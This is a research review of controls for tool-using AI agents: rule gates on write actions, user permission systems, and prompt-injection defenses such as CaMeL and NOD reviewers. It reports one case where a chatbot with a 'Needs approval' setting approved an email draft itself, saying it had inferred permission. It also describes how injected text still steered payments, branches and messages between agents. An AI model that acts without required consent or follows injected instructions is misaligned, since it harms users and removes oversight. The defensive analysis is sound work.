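| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write actions that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Number of write actions | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
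| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

In retail, violations fell sharply, but the assistant did not complete more tasks. Most of the blocked calls were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. The benchmark's score doesn't count these violations, so conversations that broke the policy had been getting full marks. If one reads the confirmation rule as letting a single "yes" cover several announced changes, the gate's improvement in violation-free retail tasks shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7.

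The airline improvement also calls for some caution. Yu and colleagues used the same ten rules with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. But the model made only 28 write actions in 250 runs. Since 117 runs succeeded, at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing in the database. An assistant can evidently do fairly well on these airline tasks by leaving most bookings alone, so they are a favourable test for gates.

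Still, the rules worked with a second model without any changes, which helps with control because an operator who replaces the model can keep its tested rules. The compiled airline rules also did at least as well as 16 handwritten rules, with 47.6% of tasks completed compared with 42.8%.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical check to this process. A language model drafts rules, and a solver searches for any combination of facts that would satisfy the rules while violating a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators confirm the final version before it takes effect. The solver can prove that the rules meet the stated requirements, but not that those requirements cover everything the company cares about.

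### Permissions that users set

An airline can write one policy for all its customers, but a personal assistant that handles someone's email needs permissions that depend on the user. One person may want it to send passport details to a travel agent, and another may not. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems for setting these permissions. Some let users write rules in ordinary language, some offer choices like those on a phone ("always", "once" or "never"), and others predict what the user would want.

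The reviewers looked for three properties: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Each property appeared in about half the systems, but no system fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The products may have changed since, but at the time they mostly offered a choice between frequent requests for approval and automatic decisions that users could barely control:

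- ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.
- Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but it sometimes approved actions itself. In one case it created an email draft without asking, and then explained that it had inferred permission from the request.
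- Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session once they had granted it.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an automatic reviewer that was off by default. Users could turn it on for all tools in a session but not for selected ones.

The Claude chatbot's behaviour matters most for controllability. A user who selects "Needs approval" can reasonably expect that nothing will happen without their consent, and the label doesn't indicate that a model may allow an action without it.

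People who see too many permission requests may stop reading them. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which overwhelmed users granted more access than they should have, but did not measure this effect in the five products. If someone approves the fiftieth request out of habit, the trace will show a valid approval even though it provided almost no protection.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest asking the user once to approve a group of related actions and reusing that approval while its conditions hold. The system would ask again only when an action goes beyond that approval or when it is unclear whether it does. This requires a precise record of what the user agreed to. If the Denver customer approves cancelling one ticket, that approval shouldn't cover a relative's ticket on the same booking.

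### Rules that need judgement

Some rules are harder to code than the insurance check. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the rules in three benchmarks, including τ²-bench, and found that code could enforce 74% of them. Of these, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly of the inputs to a tool. In their experiments, such checks maintained or raised task success.

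That 74% may be too optimistic for assistants in general, because the researchers chose benchmarks with rules precise enough to verify. Of the 80 benchmarks they surveyed, 85% had no such rules. Many contained only instructions such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the term. Someone has to decide what a rule like that requires before a developer can write a gate for it.

Even a detailed policy leaves room for disagreement. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 159 write actions using the same policy clauses that their hand-written rules encode, and the model and the rules agreed on only about half. In 30 of the 77 disagreements, the model got a fact wrong. In another 43, the policy allowed more than one reading, for instance on whether one "yes" can cover two changes. The airline has to settle that question itself, because the policy doesn't contain an answer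 for code or a model to apply.

When a rule needs judgement, as with the sick parent, the airline could send the request to staff, use a reviewer model, or have a model sort the customer's reason into a fixed category for the gate to check. *ActGov* uses the last method for facts that code can't extract from text. The gate always makes the same decision for the same category, but the guarantee depends on the model choosing the right category. More generally, Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE enforces the policy correctly only if the facts it receives are accurate.

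It therefore helps if as few rules as possible depend on the model's judgement. If the model wrongly classifies a reason as medical, the airline may cancel an insured ticket that it shouldn't have. The same mistake can't cancel the uninsured Denver ticket, because the insurance check doesn't use the model's answer.

### Wrong rules and missing facts

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system for checking tool calls, warns that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still lead to a wrong decision. NOMOS had examples of all three. Its airline rule against modifying basic economy flights also stopped customers from moving to a better cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules couldn't reveal it.

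Missing rules are harder to notice, because a call that should be blocked simply goes through. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 involved two clauses missing from the compiled rules. One concerned where refunds may go, and the other forbade exchanging an item for itself.

Testing against old conversations can catch some errors before they affect customers. In a trial with τ²-bench's telecom policy, one instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. From this, the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is when the company needs to send them. The rule was well formed, so it passed the structural checks. When Yu and colleagues replayed it over successful conversations, it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. *ToolGuardian* also recommends test scenarios written by people who didn't write the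 rules, and tests that deliberately alter a rule to see whether the change is detected.

A correct rule can lose necessary detail before it reaches the system that enforces it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice, but the mail service receives only a general permission to send mail. The service checks that permission correctly but would still let the assistant send the summary, or anything else, to Bob.

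The developer also has to decide what happens when the gate fails. Reddy and colleagues' gates allow the call if their code crashes, so that a programming error won't stop legitimate work. This is reasonable in an experiment, but the guarantee no longer holds when the check crashes. If the booking database times out during the Denver lookup, such a gate could let the cancellation through.

Even without a crash, the wording of a rule can determine what happens when a fact is missing. Compare two versions of the insurance rule for tickets that qualify on no other ground:

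```
deny  if booking.insured == "no"
allow only if booking.insured == "yes"
```

The two rules give the same result when the recorded value is "yes" or "no". If it is "unknown", only the second rule blocks the cancellation. For a write action that is hard to undo, the second rule is usually safer, perhaps with an option to ask staff during an outage.

Blocking by default can also stop legitimate tasks, however. In AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, one of NOMOS's rules checked an input called "recipient", which some of the tools it was supposed to guard didn't have. The rule never blocked those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After the researchers corrected it, none of the attacks' harmful calls ran, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The corrected rule blocked writes to any person, channel or address that the user hadn't named, and an assistant often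 has to find these by reading messages. In banking tasks, completion fell by only 8.3 points under NOMOS, because users more often named the people they wanted to pay or had paid them before.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A gate that checks each action separately can allow a series of actions that the operator would never have approved together. Yu and colleagues' banking rules allowed payments to anyone the user had named or paid before. The rules stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but some hidden instructions still caused payments to people the user knew. The Llama model made such payments in 11 of 140 attacked runs, for a total of $41,250. Four payments of $10,000 made up $40,000 of this, in a task where the user had only asked a question.

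A limit of $10,000 per payment would have allowed all four payments, but a limit on the total would have stopped them if the gate had recorded earlier payments. A better rule would also link each payment to a request for it, which Yu and colleagues suggest but haven't tested.

An overall limit is harder to enforce when several agents work at once. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises one purchase. The main agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one item, and together they buy two, although each stays within its own limit. To prevent this, the system needs one shared record of the remaining allowance, and has to check and reserve that allowance in a single step. Otherwise, both agents could see that one purchase remains and go ahead.

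Retries can cause the same problem with only one agent. Suppose the airline's assistant requests a $100 travel voucher, but the connection fails before a reply arrives. The voucher may or may not have been issued. If the assistant tries again, a gate that checks only whether the customer qualifies for a $100 voucher will allow the second call, and the customer may receive $200.

Payment systems commonly give each operation an identifier that stays the same across retries, so the service can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that this may not be enough for a language model, which could respond to the failure by trying something different, such as two $50 vouchers or a refund through another tool. The gate wouldn't recognise these as retries because their identifiers would be new, so it should count the first voucher against the customer's allowance until the airline's records show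 whether the assistant issued it.

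## Keeping untrusted text away from the part that acts

Under Yu and colleagues' banking rules, hidden instructions could still cause payments to people the user knew. A gate does not address why a model proposes a call. Another defence does, by ensuring that the part choosing the actions never reads text written by outsiders.

### Instructions and data in one text

A language model $M$ receives its instructions $p$ and any data $d$, such as an email it has fetched, joined into a single text:

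$$\text{output} = M(p \,\|\, d)$$

Developers can mark where the data begins, but the model respects the mark only because of its training, which usually works but not always. If someone has written a sentence in the email that looks like an instruction, the model may carry it out, which is called prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the user supplies the text, from indirect injection, where the text is in an email, web page or document that the assistant reads during a task. Separation defends against indirect injection.

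Training and filters make prompt injection attacks succeed less often. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that this isn't enough, because an attacker can keep searching for the 1% of attacks that a 99% effective filter misses. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose restricting agents so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text can't trigger harmful actions. According to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, research since 2024 has converged on enforcing security outside the model.

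### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, runs the tools, stores each result under a name, and shows the privileged model only the names.

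Suppose a user writes, "Send the contract to the address in Ana's latest email."

1. The privileged model requests Ana's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$EMAIL` and reports only that it has done so.
2. The privileged model asks for the address in `$EMAIL`. The controller gives the text of the email to the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model returns an address, which the controller stores as `$ADDRESS`.
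4. The privileged model requests the contract from the user's files, which becomes `$CONTRACT`, and calls the email tool with `$ADDRESS` and `$CONTRACT`.
5. The controller replaces both names with their values and sends the email.

The privileged model can move these references around but can't open them. If Ana's email contains an instruction to delete the user's files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything.

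Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats its purpose. It also has a flaw that became known only after two years. The email could cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, and the assistant would then carry out every step as planned but send the contract to a stranger.

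### A planner that sees only trusted input

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an early formal version of this separation, called an f-secure system. A language model plans one step at a time, in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. A rule-based executor carries out the step, and a security monitor, also ordinary code, decides whether the planner may read the result.

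The monitor labels every piece of information as trusted or untrusted. Anything made from several inputs is trusted only if all of them are, so a file that merges the user's notes with a downloaded document is untrusted. Because the monitor labels each item separately, the planner can still read two emails from colleagues when the same search also returns one from a stranger. If a colleague's email reports a budget above $1,000, the planner can decide to alert a manager.

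The guarantee concerns the plan, meaning the sequence of steps $\pi$ that the system generates for a request $q$. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be two versions of all the information the assistant can reach, with the same trusted items but any differences at all in the untrusted ones. Then:

$$\Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_1] = \Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_2]$$

An attacker who can rewrite all the untrusted text still can't make any plan more or less likely. The proof holds however the model works, as long as untrusted text never reaches it. That depends on the labels, so if the user has marked a colleague as trusted and that colleague forwards a stranger's message, the planner may read the stranger's words.

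Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao tested four models on a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool results. In the benchmark's basic version, the success rate of attacks against an ordinary agent ranged from 17.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 51.6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. None succeeded against the f-secure system. On three separate sets of tool-use exercises, GPT-4 Turbo completed every task in two sets, both with the f-secure system and as an ordinary agent. On the third, it completed 95% with the f-secure system and 90% as an ordinary agent. But the f-secure system's monitor treated every tool result in the attack tests as untrusted, and the paper doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the assistant could complete under that restriction.

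### CaMeL and the source of each value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in 2025, addresses the problem of the wrong address. As Willison explains it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the contract, it might write:

```
email    = get_latest_email(sender="Ana")
address  = quarantined_model("Find the address for the contract", email)
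contract = get_file("contract")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=contract)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where each value came from and who may read it. Since `address` comes from `email`, which an outsider wrote, the interpreter treats `address` as untrusted too. A rule can require a trusted recipient before `send_email` runs. If the address is already trusted under the user's rules, the email goes out. Otherwise, the assistant shows the user the address and asks for approval.

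An ordinary gate could also check the recipient against a list of contacts. The tags let it distinguish an address the user typed from the same address found in an email, and apply a stricter rule to the one from the email. But somebody has to write and maintain these rules, and frequent approval requests can lead users to approve them out of habit, as described earlier.

The division also helps protect privacy. Finding an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's device. The company that supplies the privileged model then never receives the user's emails.

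### How well CaMeL works

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a central agent delegates work to specialised agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and design. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
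| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so these results come from the fixed program alone.

When each agent used CaMeL, the attacks that still succeeded all did so at the boundary between two agents. Suppose the central agent has a web page summary that its own planner has never read. It sends the email agent the message "Send Dora the following summary", followed by the text. The email agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner reads words that came from the web page, even though both agents have followed CaMeL correctly.

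Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. In any hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask for any tool's result and have it passed to another tool or agent. Multi-CaMeL solves this by splitting each message into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of references, which the planner can't open. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result.

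The protection makes assistants less capable. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger drop in usefulness. In its adapted run of the original AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which checks individual tool calls, completed 59 and let 24 attacks through. The paper's own system also completed 59 and let 4 attacks through. Results probably differ this much between studies because of the models used and how developers set up the tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for instance, had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the planner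 has to write code for data it hasn't seen. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in *ToolFence* (2026).

### Letting restricted data through

References don't help when the planner needs to know what a text contains, as when a shopping assistant compares products using their reviews. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model can pass on only four types of data: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a sentence, but a long enough series of numbers could encode one, so the developer also has to limit the length of any list the model passes on. Willison had already suggested an exception for fixed categories, and this design extends it to whole tasks.

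The researchers built three assistants:

- The shopping assistant receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. It uses the median of each.
- The calendar assistant receives the times that the other person has suggested, chosen from a fixed list of slots. A description of the meeting passes through as a reference.
- The bug-fixing assistant receives the type of bug, the numbers of the suspect files and lines, and the role each passage of code might play. It never reads the bug report.

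| Assistant and model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, separated | Attacks succeeding, ordinary | Attacks succeeding, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Turning a suggested meeting time into a list item loses almost no information. But a bug report explains what went wrong, and without that explanation the assistant fixed about a third fewer bugs. The developers also had to do considerable testing to decide which facts to pass on.

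### When the next step depends on the text

Suppose Ana writes that the contract should go to her lawyer, whose address is on the firm's website. An assistant that could read the email would visit the website. The CaMeL program above has no step for that, so it would fail unless the planner had foreseen this and written a second branch. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL failed because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. In some cases, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for other dates, and the program continued anyway.

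Type-directed separation could help with Ana's email. The quarantined model would choose from "address given", "address elsewhere" and "no address", and the planner would use that choice to pick the next step. The address itself could remain a reference. But the developer would have to think of the three cases first.

The planner can also write many more branches itself. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this with assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an assistant normally looks at the screen before every action, but here the planner never sees it. The planner writes the whole program in advance, including questions for a quarantined model, such as whether a login page is showing, and a branch for each answer. These programs contained 39.7 branches on average, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

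On the first attempt, the separated design completed 31 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in the ordinary way. Within five attempts, it completed 62. The researchers describe the second figure as keeping 57% of performance, but this assumes there is a way to identify the successful attempt. The design used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the ordinary assistant. A variant that calls the planner again at every step, but still hides the results from it, used 29.6 times as many.

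Stronger models will probably anticipate more cases, which fits the smaller losses that Peters-Gill and colleagues found for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planning can't help with a request such as "Do whatever Ana asks in her email", where the user wants outside text to determine the actions. The developer can limit Ana's requests to a fixed list of actions or have the user approve each one, but if the assistant follows the email without such checks, the guarantee no longer holds.

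### Why a better model doesn't supply the guarantee

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks both with and without CaMeL, but the reasons for trusting the two results differ. Zero successful attacks in 949 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 0.4%, and the result covers only the attacks in that benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading it as general immunity, and cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

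With separation, the planner can't follow an instruction in an email because it never receives the email. This holds even if the quarantined model follows every instruction it reads. In these tests, the same model did both jobs in separate calls, so the protection came from what each call could read and do. A better model makes the separated assistant more useful, but giving that model both the outside text and the tools would remove the guarantee, even if it rarely made mistakes.

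The guarantee is fairly narrow. It limits the assistant to actions in a program that outsiders couldn't influence, but outsiders can still influence which branch of it runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests, a misleading screen could make the quarantined model give a wrong answer and send the program down a branch that suited the attacker. Checking the answer against the page's code or with a second model did not reliably prevent this.

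Outside text can also affect the content of a permitted action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A calendar entry can change the text of the email, though not its recipient. Similarly, a dishonest review can still earn a high score and lead the shopping assistant to a bad product, and a false summary can mislead the user.

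Information can leak through behaviour that the rules don't cover. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that if the number of times a program contacts a website equals a private number, the website's owner can learn that number by counting the visits. The code that enforces the separation may also have faults. CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when an untrusted value determines which branch runs, and multi-CaMeL has inherited this weakness.

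Finally, all these designs trust the user's own message. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, provided the user doesn't paste in text from elsewhere. But at the airline the user is the customer, so the Denver customer's claim to have insurance would reach the planner as part of a trusted request, and separation would not stop the cancellation.

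## How the agents work together, and whether they need to be separate models

In the tests of CaMeL, the same language model planned in one call and read outside text in another. An assistant can therefore have several agents that share one model. Each extra agent adds messages and model calls, so a developer needs to know how it benefits the operator.

### Three ways to connect the parts

The parts can run in sequence, each passing its output to the next, as in the old pipeline. A central agent can coordinate them by handing out the work and collecting the results. The parts can also share a state record, which all of them read and usually one updates.

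Each arrangement could mishandle the Denver request differently. In a sequence, the first part might report only that the customer wants to cancel an insured flight, and later parts would have no indication that the insurance was only the customer's claim. A coordinator could send another agent to check the booking, but would depend on that agent's report. With a shared record, the part that proposes the cancellation and the part that reviews it use the same entries, including any mistakes.

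*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same tools and computing budget. Coordination overhead relative to the single agent was 58% when the agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers, 263% when they all exchanged messages, 285% when they had a coordinator, and 515% when they had a coordinator and also messaged each other directly.

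Whether a team was worth this overhead depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could research several sources at once, a coordinator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. In a Minecraft crafting test, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. On office tasks, teams scored between 11% lower and 6% higher. Cancelling a flight is closer to crafting than to financial research, because the assistant has to look up the booking, check the policy, get confirmation and cancel, in that order. An airline therefore has little to gain from agents working in parallel, though it might still benefit from a better record or a second opinion before a write action.

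### What a message has to contain

Standards for messages between software agents are older than language models. *LDP* (2026) traces them from KQML and FIPA-ACL, in the 1990s and 2000s, to the Agent2Agent protocol that Google introduced in 2025. According to *VST* (2026), the older standards already separated a message's routing details from its content, whereas today's language-model agents exchange free text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a minimal format with IDs for the message and the conversation, the sender, receiver, time, content, message type (such as "request", "propose" or "reject"), and the ID of the message it answers.

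From these fields, an engineer can tell who sent each message and in what order, but not whether the content was true. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, splits each message into three parts and checks some of the content. The first part is a fixed-format line giving the sender's position, goal and intended action, the second is an observation taken from the available evidence, and the third is one short sentence from the model. Code rejects messages with invented quantities or unsupported locations.

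An approval also has to identify exactly what it covers. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that queries a company's data. Its code ties each approval to one tool name and one set of inputs, so a query with a different date range needs a new approval. Without this rule, an airline's assistant could get approval to cancel a flight to Chicago and use it to cancel a flight to Denver.

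Putting these requirements together, the record of a review might look like this:

```
call:          cancel_reservation(reservation_id = "D4X9")
proposed by:   Operator, message 31
state used:    version 6
evidence:      insurance_verified = no    (booking record)
               insurance_claimed  = yes   (customer, message 1)
decision:      revise
rule:          cancellation needs one of four grounds
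reason:        none of the four applies to this booking
```

Code should fill in the first four fields, because a model could copy them wrongly. The reviewer then supplies only the last three.

### The Denver request in NOD

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *No Action Without a NOD*, describe a customer-service assistant that combines a shared record with a reviewer model, which is a language model that judges another model's proposed action before it runs. NOD stands for its three agents:

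- The Navigator keeps the state record. It covers the customer's goal, any constraints, missing information, relevant bookings, subtasks and a summary of the conversation.
- The Operator reads the record and the recent conversation, then either writes to the customer or proposes a tool call.
- The Director reviews write actions and returns "pass", "revise" or "abort". Lookups run without review.

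The Denver request would go through NOD as follows:

1. The Navigator records that the customer wants to cancel Friday's flight, and lists the user ID, reservation number and reason as missing.
2. The Operator asks for these details and looks up the booking. The Navigator's instructions tell it to treat tool results as the source of truth, so it should record that the booking has no insurance.
3. The Operator reads this and refuses the cancellation. The Director never runs, because nobody has proposed a write action.
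4. Suppose instead that the Navigator wrongly records the customer as insured. The Operator gets the customer's yes and proposes the cancellation. The Director compares the proposal with the record, the conversation and the policy, and returns "revise" with a note that the booking shows no insurance.
5. The Navigator corrects the record, and the Operator explains the refusal. If the Operator proposes the cancellation again, the Director can return "abort", which blocks it.

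An engineer can read the output of every step, but the design has three weaknesses. The record has no separate fields for claimed and verified facts, which makes the mistake in step 4 more likely. The Director is instructed to leave the explanation blank when it approves an action, so the trace would not show which rule the Director had applied when it allowed a cancellation. The Director is also a model, so it can miss a violation that a coded gate would always catch.

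### What the record and the Director contributed

Yang and colleagues tested NOD on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. In the main tests, smaller open-weight models served as Navigator and Operator, while the Director was GPT-5.1, a much stronger model. They also removed or changed parts of the system. The table gives averages over the four Qwen models they used, which have 8 to 32 billion parameters.

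| Design | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Retail writes correct | Airline writes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 41.2% | 35.2% | 77.4% | 82.0% |
| State record, no Director | 50.0% | 39.3% | 78.1% | 82.5% |
| State record, GPT-5.1 sometimes rebuilds it | 52.9% | 39.2% | 79.8% | 84.8% |
| State record, same model as Director | 48.8% | 39.8% | 78.8% | 88.2% |
| State record, GPT-5.1 as Director, no "abort" | 55.2% | 46.5% | 79.8% | 90.1% |
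| Full NOD, GPT-5.1 as Director | 53.4% | 43.7% | 87.4% | 91.5% |

The state record alone provided most of the improvement in retail and about half of it in airline. Adding a Director that used the same small model hardly increased the number of tasks completed, although it made airline writes more accurate. A GPT-5.1 Director helped much more. The assistant improved little when GPT-5.1 only rebuilt the record at the points where it would otherwise have asked for a revision, so access to GPT-5.1 wasn't enough by itself. The assistant did better when GPT-5.1 also identified what was wrong.

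The record helped most in long conversations. Yang and colleagues divided the tasks into thirds by the length of the conversation when the model worked alone. In the longest third, the record raised the success rate from 29.0% to 38.4% on retail tasks (a relative gain of 33%) and from 17.6% to 29.4% on airline tasks (67%). The relative gain in shorter conversations was at most 17%. Some of the long conversations may have been long because the model was already doing badly, which would leave more room for improvement.

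How much the record helps also depends on which model plays the customer. Qwen3-32B, which played the customer in the main tests, tended to answer a request for confirmation with a plain yes. GPT-5.1, in the same role, often repeated its earlier requirements, which gave the assistant another chance to pick up anything it had missed. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in retail, the record added 7.6 points to the success rate with Qwen3-32B as the customer and 3.5 with GPT-5.1.

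Policy violations were the main cause of failure in 20.6% of retail runs when the model worked alone, but in only 9.2% with the full system. On the airline tasks, the full system cut the share from 31.7% to 10.5%. GPT-5.1 assigned the causes, and people agreed with 91 of the 100 labels they checked. GPT-5.1 was also the Director, so it could have overlooked the same violations in both roles.

The paper tracks three causes of failure: policy violations, invented tool use and misunderstandings of what the customer wanted. On the airline tasks, these fell by 25 points in total, but the success rate rose by only 8.5. Other failures must therefore have increased by about 17 points, and some were probably tasks left unfinished after the Director blocked an action.

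The "abort" option has this drawback too. Compared with a Director that could only ask for revisions, the full system made more accurate writes but completed fewer tasks. Stricter review usually had the same effect. For the 14-billion-parameter model on retail tasks, changing the Director's instructions from lenient to strict raised the share of correct writes from 83.4% to 87.7% but lowered the success rate from 50.9% to 45.3%. On airline tasks, the strict version again had the most accurate writes and completed the fewest tasks, but the middle setting completed slightly more than the lenient one.

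When GPT-5.1 filled all three roles, NOD raised its success rate from 60.8% to 69.3% in retail and from 52.0% to 54.0% in airline. The retail result shows that the design can help even without a stronger model as reviewer. However, Yang and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.1 with the record but no Director, so the retail gain could come mostly from the record. The airline gain amounts to three more successes in 150 runs, too few to mean much. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of four tool-use benchmarks including τ²-bench, experts disagreed with the automatic score on 92 of 496 tasks, which is another reason to ignore small differences.

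### When a reviewer is worth using

A reviewer can correct mistakes, but it can also spoil good decisions. If the assistant is right a share $p$ of the time, and the reviewer fixes a share $h$ of its wrong actions and spoils a share $d$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by:

$$(1-p)\,h - p\,d$$

A more accurate assistant gives a reviewer fewer mistakes to fix and more correct actions to spoil. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) reports that its best reviewer corrected 36.8% of errors and spoiled 11.7% of correct answers, which it describes as a benefit-to-risk ratio of about three to one. At those rates, a reviewer would lower the accuracy of any assistant that was already right more than about 76% of the time. The paper's assistant was right about 91% of the time, yet its accuracy rose slightly with the reviewer. The two percentages therefore can't describe all its wrong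 and right answers, and the ratio doesn't reliably show whether the reviewer is worth using.

The same researchers tested a GPT-4o agent with a GPT-4o reviewer on τ²-bench, where the reviewer checked every response rather than only write actions. The success rate rose from 41.2% to 64.0% in telecom but barely changed in airline (42.0% to 40.7%) or retail (62.9% to 62.6%). Conversations took 2.4 times as long, with nearly one reviewer call per turn.

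Reviewing only some actions would cost less, but developers need to know which ones to review. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed actions in ordinary use can be misleading, because an operator may send the hardest cases for review. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly deciding whether another model would review each tool call. They used the retail tasks, with GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer. It could approve a call, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

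With GPT-5 nano as the assistant, reviewing cancellations and item changes clearly raised success, while the effect of reviewing payment changes was uncertain. Reviewing lookups that identified the customer or retrieved an order also helped, although NOD would let these run unchecked. With the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect of reviewing lookups was close to zero, but reviewing account lookups still helped. The researchers tested many groups of actions without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the apparent effects may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest choosing which calls to review for each assistant, and checking that choice again when the model changes.

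### One model playing every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests a cheaper alternative to a team of agents that all use the same model. One model plays every role in a single conversation. At the start of each role's turn, code adds that role's instructions to the conversation, and the model writes that role's contribution.

In principle, this can reproduce the team exactly. At step $t$, both designs give the model $b$ the instructions $p_{i_t}$ for the current role and the history $h_{t-1}$, and it writes a message $m_t$:

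$$m_t \sim b(\,\cdot \mid p_{i_t}, h_{t-1})$$

Both designs will produce the same conversations with the same probabilities if the tools behave predictably, the history determines whose turn it is, and both designs use the same random choices. This assumes that every agent in the team sees the whole history, so it doesn't cover agents that developers deliberately keep from seeing something, such as a planner that must never read outside emails.

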